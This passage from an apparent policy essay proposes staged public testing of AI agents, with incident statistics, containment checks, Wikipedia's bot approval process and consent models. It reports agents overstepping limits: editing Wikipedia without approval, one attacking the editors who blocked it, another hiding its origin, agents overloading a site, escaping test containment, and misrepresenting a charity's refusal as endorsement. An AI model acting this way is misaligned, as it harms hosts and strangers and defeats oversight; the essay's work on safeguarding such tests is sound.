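| 1. Sealed simulation | None from outsiders, as long as nothing reaches them | Invented firms, inboxes and money | An outside reviewer accepts the plan and the evidence of containment | The agent reaches any real person or outside system |
| 2. Recruited counterparts | Informed consent from each of 300 volunteers | Messages to volunteers only; the company covers their losses | 3,000 simulated deals without a serious incident | One serious incident, or one message to anyone else |
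| 3. A host that has agreed | Written agreement from an online marketplace; notice to its members, who can block the agent | One labelled account; up to 3,000 members; at most $200 a deal | 300 volunteers without a serious incident | One serious incident, or a request from the marketplace |
| 4. Capped open trial | None beforehand; each firm can refuse with one reply | 300 new firms a week for ten weeks; no second message without an answer; a person approves each payment | 3,000 members without a serious incident, and the reviewer's approval | One serious incident, or complaints from more than 2% of firms in a week |
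| 5. General use | The customer's agreement; hosts can still refuse | A cap on contacts that rises with the agent's record | 3,000 firms without a serious incident; published results | Incidents above a published rate send the agent back a stage |

The company has to define a serious incident before the first stage, or it will be tempted to decide afterwards that nothing serious happened. For this agent, the definition could include causing any outsider to lose more than $50, making a false claim about a real person or firm, posing as a human, writing again to someone who has refused, and entering an account without permission. Under that definition, the AI Village's emails to charities would have ended the trial almost immediately.

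The reviewer should not work for the company, because AGS and Cruise both left the worst result out of what they gave regulators. The reviewer should also have to answer by a fixed date and give reasons. If silence counted as a refusal that the reviewer still had to explain, neither side could gain by waiting.

Stage 4 is the hardest to justify, because the firms have not agreed to anything. An outside reviewer can check that the agent has met the criteria, but has no more right to give away a stranger's time than Princeton's ethics board had. Stage 4 can be justified only because anyone may write to a furniture dealer once, politely and honestly, to ask about a desk. The agent may therefore do only what a courteous stranger could do without asking permission. It should say that it is an AI agent on trial, name the company and give the address of a person who can stop it. A trial doesn't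 belong in stage 4 if it depends on hiding any of this or on pressing people who haven't answered.

### How many contacts are enough

The table uses 300 and 3,000 because of a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose a serious incident occurs in a fraction p of contacts, and that contacts are independent. The chance of seeing no incident in n contacts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%:

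(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n contacts without a serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). The bound is about 1% after 300 such contacts and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were 1%, an agent would complete 300 contacts without a serious incident only about 5% of the time.

The rule also helps show where to put the large increases. After n clean contacts, a next stage with m contacts could produce up to about 3m/n serious incidents if nobody stopped it. That is about 30 incidents when going from 300 volunteers to 3,000 marketplace members, and about three when going from those members to 3,000 strangers. The tenfold increase should therefore come in the marketplace, where a host has agreed and members can block the agent. Stopping at the first incident should keep the actual number much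 lower, but only if the company finds out in time. The trial takes ten weeks because the stop rule would be useless if the company emailed all 3,000 firms on one day.

A clean record is weaker evidence if failures come in clusters. If the agent deals with firms in groups of ten and each group succeeds or fails together, 3,000 contacts give only as much evidence as 300 independent ones. A bound on the failure rate from stage 2 also may not hold in stage 4, because volunteers are kinder than strangers, some of whom will try to cheat the agent.

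Repeated attempts make it more likely that an agent will pass by chance. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of an agent, each with a true incident rate of 1%, on 300 volunteers each. The chance that at least one version passes with no incidents is about 63%, so the reviewer needs to know about the versions that failed. After one incident in n contacts, the upper bound on the incident rate rises to about 4.7/n, so a company that keeps counting would need about 4,700 contacts to support a rate of 0.1%. If it repairs the agent instead, it should start the count again.

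Even a successful stage 4 allows only a modest claim. At three minutes per email, the trial uses 150 hours of strangers' time to support a serious incident rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a million contacts in general use would produce 1,000 serious incidents. The company should therefore raise the stage 5 cap gradually and set money aside for the people those incidents harm.

### Showing that containment works

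The escapes of summer 2026 showed that a company's belief in its own containment is poor evidence that a test is sealed. It would be better for the reviewer to ask for results than for a description of the barriers:

- An independent team tries to make the agent reach an outside person or system, and fails.
- Staff learn of any attempt to leave within minutes, and the test stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false.
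- One person can stop every copy of the agent, and a drill shows how long this takes.
- A record that the agent cannot alter shows everyone it contacted, so the company can tell them within a day.

Counting runs without an escape can't replace these demonstrations. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 independent runs without an escape to support a claim that the escape rate is at most one in 100,000. That is more than twice the number of runs in Anthropic's first review. These runs would also be weak evidence about a more capable model, which may find a way out that its predecessor missed. The company should therefore repeat the demonstrations for each new model.

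A good rule for deciding what the barriers must cover is to assume, as staff at the chat network Libera.Chat do, that a language model can take any action its software allows, whatever its instructions (Libera.Chat, *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026*, 2026). On that assumption, telling the furniture agent to write only to volunteers does not contain it. Its software must block messages to anyone else.

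### How Wikipedia says yes or no

Stage 3 depends on a host that can approve or refuse a test, and Wikipedia had a procedure for this long before AI agents. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator must get approval for each task a bot will perform, though they may make a few test edits on practice pages before applying. The operator describes precisely what the bot will do, and other editors can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a group of volunteers approved by the community, typically allows a short supervised trial first. The operator must check the trial edits and repair any damage. Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval.

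This is a small staged release with a host in charge, and some of its rules would suit agents well. The bot's page must prominently identify its operator's account. Trial edits must be slow enough for people to review. A completely new task usually needs a new request, so approval to fix links does not allow a bot to rewrite articles. Unsupervised bots normally may not correct spelling, because too many corrections depend on context.

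The procedure works less well when the operator ignores it. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that began creating articles in March 2026 without approval. Volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated, the agent confirmed that it was an AI, and an editor blocked it. It then used the one page it could still edit to accuse editors of misconduct. Some editors thought the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents, but others pointed out that the old rules were meant to catch bots that edit fast, and agents can work at a human pace. A second suspected agent hid its origin and ignored warnings.

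Wikipedia's rules also did not keep out agents whose owner had never meant to send them. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents attempted edits without the required disclosure and approval, tried unsuccessfully to misuse a public note-taking tool, and made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, complained that its staff and volunteers had to find the activity and clean up after the agents. It asked that website owners at least be able to identify agents easily and choose how to deal with them. A host can make little use of a right to refuse agents if it needs an investigation to learn that one has visited.

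### What communities let agents do unasked

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 popular code repositories and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Of these, 60 welcomed AI help, 32 permitted it and 26 discouraged it. But 74% of the policies require a human to take part in the contribution, which amounts to refusing a test of an agent working alone. The project uv, which makes a tool for managing Python software, welcomes AI help but bars autonomous agents outright.

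The reasons are mostly practical. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) compared policies at 70 open-source organisations and found that most put reviewers' workload and code quality ahead of copyright. Outright bans began with projects such as the operating systems Gentoo and NetBSD and have spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 67 projects with AI rules and sorted them into those that prohibit AI contributions, those that set boundaries and hold a person accountable, and those that apply their usual quality standards to everyone. They mention a 19,000-line AI-generated change to Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript. The contributor was a member of the project's own steering committee, but someone still had to review all that code, and more than 80 developers signed a petition for a ban.

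Two communities openly discussed restricting AI in 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in a discussion that overwhelmingly supported barring AI-generated text from articles. Editors may still use AI to suggest refinements to their own writing. At a meeting in July, Libera.Chat reaffirmed that it should ban agent software able to "wander", and that bots need permission from a channel's operators before joining. It decided not to list forbidden programs by name because it believed that agents and their operators tend to check such a list for their own program and assume they are exempt if it isn't there.

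These communities let people use AI much more readily than they let agents act alone. But the people who took part in the discussion were the ones who do the reviewing and cleaning up. Wikipedia's readers, who might gain from more articles, hardly figure in it, and neither do people who would like an agent to negotiate the price of a desk for them. The policies are therefore weak evidence of what the wider public wants, though they are good evidence of what hosts will accept.

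A missing policy is harder to interpret. Hora and Robbes found no AI policy in 882 of the repositories they sampled, and a tester could take this as permission. That seems fair for reading public pages, which puts little load on the host if the agent reads slowly. But it seems unfair for anything that takes up a volunteer's time, because most projects had no reason to write a rule about agents until agents arrived.

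Machine-readable rules could settle some of these cases without anyone writing an email. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts that automated visitors should stay out of. Wikimedia includes it among its longstanding policies, together with rules on how automated programs should identify themselves. But robots.txt was made for programs that copy pages. It has no way to let agents read a forum but not post there, or to name the person to ask about a trial, and visitors can ignore it. A more useful file would list permitted actions, a limit on how many are allowed, and a contact. Testers could then treat a missing file as a refusal of everything except reading.

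### Should a host's refusal be final?

One objection to giving online communities a veto is that nobody can say who belongs to them. Wikipedia has millions of occasional editors, and its bot policy warns that agreement among a few people on a little-read page has often caused controversy when others heard of it. This is a good reason to doubt quick approval of a test, but a weaker reason to override a refusal, because a refusal leaves members with the site they already use. A few moderators could therefore refuse a test, but approving one that affects many members should require wide notice and time to object.

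The objection holds when no host exists. The 3,000 furniture dealers have no shared forum or rules, so no one could veto the trial on their behalf. Each dealer can refuse further messages, and a trade association could give its views before the trial. Giving the association a veto would let it decide for dealers who never joined it.

The other objection is that a single group could block something useful to everyone, but a test that one site refuses can usually be run somewhere else. The operator of the agent on Wikipedia thought along the lines of this objection, telling 404 Media that important material was missing and that the bot could probably do a decent job of adding it, according to Gizmodo. He may have been right about the gaps, but Wikipedia's refusal did not stop him from publishing the articles elsewhere, and anyone may download a copy of the encyclopedia and test an agent on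 that. A project that wants AI contributions can also host the test. The maintainers of OpenClaw, the agent software he used, call such contributions "first-class citizens".

The argument for overriding a host's veto is stronger when the host has no real substitute and the benefit depends on reaching its users. If one marketplace handled nearly all used furniture sales, its refusal would keep agents from most buyers, including people who find haggling difficult. Even then, the marketplace should be able to refuse an early trial, because the company testing the agent could learn most of what it needs from volunteers. If the marketplace permanently banned a well-tested agent, a public authority could reasonably ask for its reasons, as competition regulators do with other dominant firms, and could require access on conditions. The company should not decide for itself to override the ban.

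### Consent, existing safeguards and reporting

People outside any host need other protections. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, the philosophers Millar and Heppner (2023) borrow three from medicine: testers should obtain informed consent, leave existing safeguards in place, and report harm. They point out that even in the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release vaccines before testing them for safety. They ask why companies are allowed to test risky AI on people who don't know about it.

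The consent principle is the hardest to apply because it requires testers to offer people a meaningful chance to opt out. Millar and Heppner say that public tests also endanger "indirect users" such as pedestrians, but do not explain how a pedestrian could opt out of a test on a public road. The furniture dealers in stage 4 can opt out only after they receive the first message.

The second principle adapts the medical rule that patients in a trial must not lose the best proven treatment. Uber broke this principle in Tempe by switching off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. The principle suits agents because a tester can follow it without knowing who might be affected. A company should not switch off a model's usual refusals, or its own checks on payments, when the agent can reach strangers. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened safeguards for tests they believed were isolated, which was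 reasonable only while the tests remained isolated.

Reporting harm is also useful when nobody can identify the people at risk beforehand. Millar and Heppner suggest that published records of harm could help later subjects give informed consent, and that an industry could agree on a level of harm at which testing must stop. The stop rules in the table set such a level.

Their definition of "safety-critical" would exclude the furniture agent, because it covers only significant risks to physical or mental wellbeing. They leave out economic and environmental harm to keep the paper manageable, but say that these should be governed too. For an agent that trades, the most likely harm is lost money, so the principles need to be extended to cover economic harm before anyone applies them.

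### Software that asks first

Some computer scientists want agents to work out for themselves when they need consent. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Munindar Singh (2022) argues that, ideally, everyone an agent's action may harm must consent to it. His criteria for valid consent largely match those for informed consent. He criticises the common practice of showing people a notice and a button, since people accept whatever terms they are given. His ideal runs into the unanimity problem, because almost any purchase may harm someone else who wanted the same item.

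Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, turn the idea into a procedure. Before acting, the agent looks up who owns the resource that the action would use or affect. If the owner is someone else who has not already agreed, the agent asks. The resulting consent is a record with five parts:

⟨giver, receiver, agreed rules, stated goal, action⟩

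The rules include when the permission begins and expires. Software then tracks the consent's status, such as under negotiation, active, withdrawn or violated. For example, the marketplace might let the furniture agent post 50 listings before June 30 to sell desks. The agent would need new consent to use the listings to collect members' addresses, because both the action and the goal would have changed.

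This would have caught some of the failures of 2025 and 2026. An agent that recorded Heifer's answer as a refusal could hardly have cited it as an endorsement if it had consulted the record. But Apeiron and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each resource has one owner, as an inbox does. The model therefore leaves out shared exposure, such as effects on a forum's attention or a quiet street. The agent also needs information about what it is affecting, and the event agent had no information that a choir wanted the hall. The model also allows an agent to state a different goal from its real one, as people sometimes do. The software can detect a broken promise later, but only after the person has agreed to a false description. The researchers have not yet built the model into a working system or tried it with users.

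If every agent asked before acting, the requests would themselves become a burden. Apeiron and colleagues include an alternative they call unsolicited consent, in which an owner gives permission before anyone asks. A dealer could publish a standing rule that agents may send one offer a week for desks, and agents would need to ask only about other things. For someone who receives a lot of email, this would be more useful than a polite request from each agent.

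### Companies screen users, not recipients

AI companies already use staged release in another form. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while watching for misuse. Companies also often give new or less restricted models to selected customers first. Screening users this way is a reasonable defence against criminals, but it does much less to prevent problems caused by well-meaning operators. Sage, whose agents wrote to Rob Pike, would probably pass any check on its identity and purpose.

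A company could extend the same approach to the people its customers' agents contact. It could require customers to show that an agent had passed the earlier stages before letting it send messages without approval. It could also count messages by recipient. A company whose model runs many agents might notice that together they were sending one person too many messages. It would have to be willing to examine that traffic and able to do so without prying into everyone's email.

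No single company would see the total, because operators can switch between companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's did, or run open models on their own machines. A shared list of people who want no contact from agents, like the US national Do Not Call Registry for phone numbers, would cover more operators. Someone trustworthy would have to run it, because spammers could also use a list of addresses. Some operators would ignore the list, but people on it would no longer have to refuse each careful tester separately.
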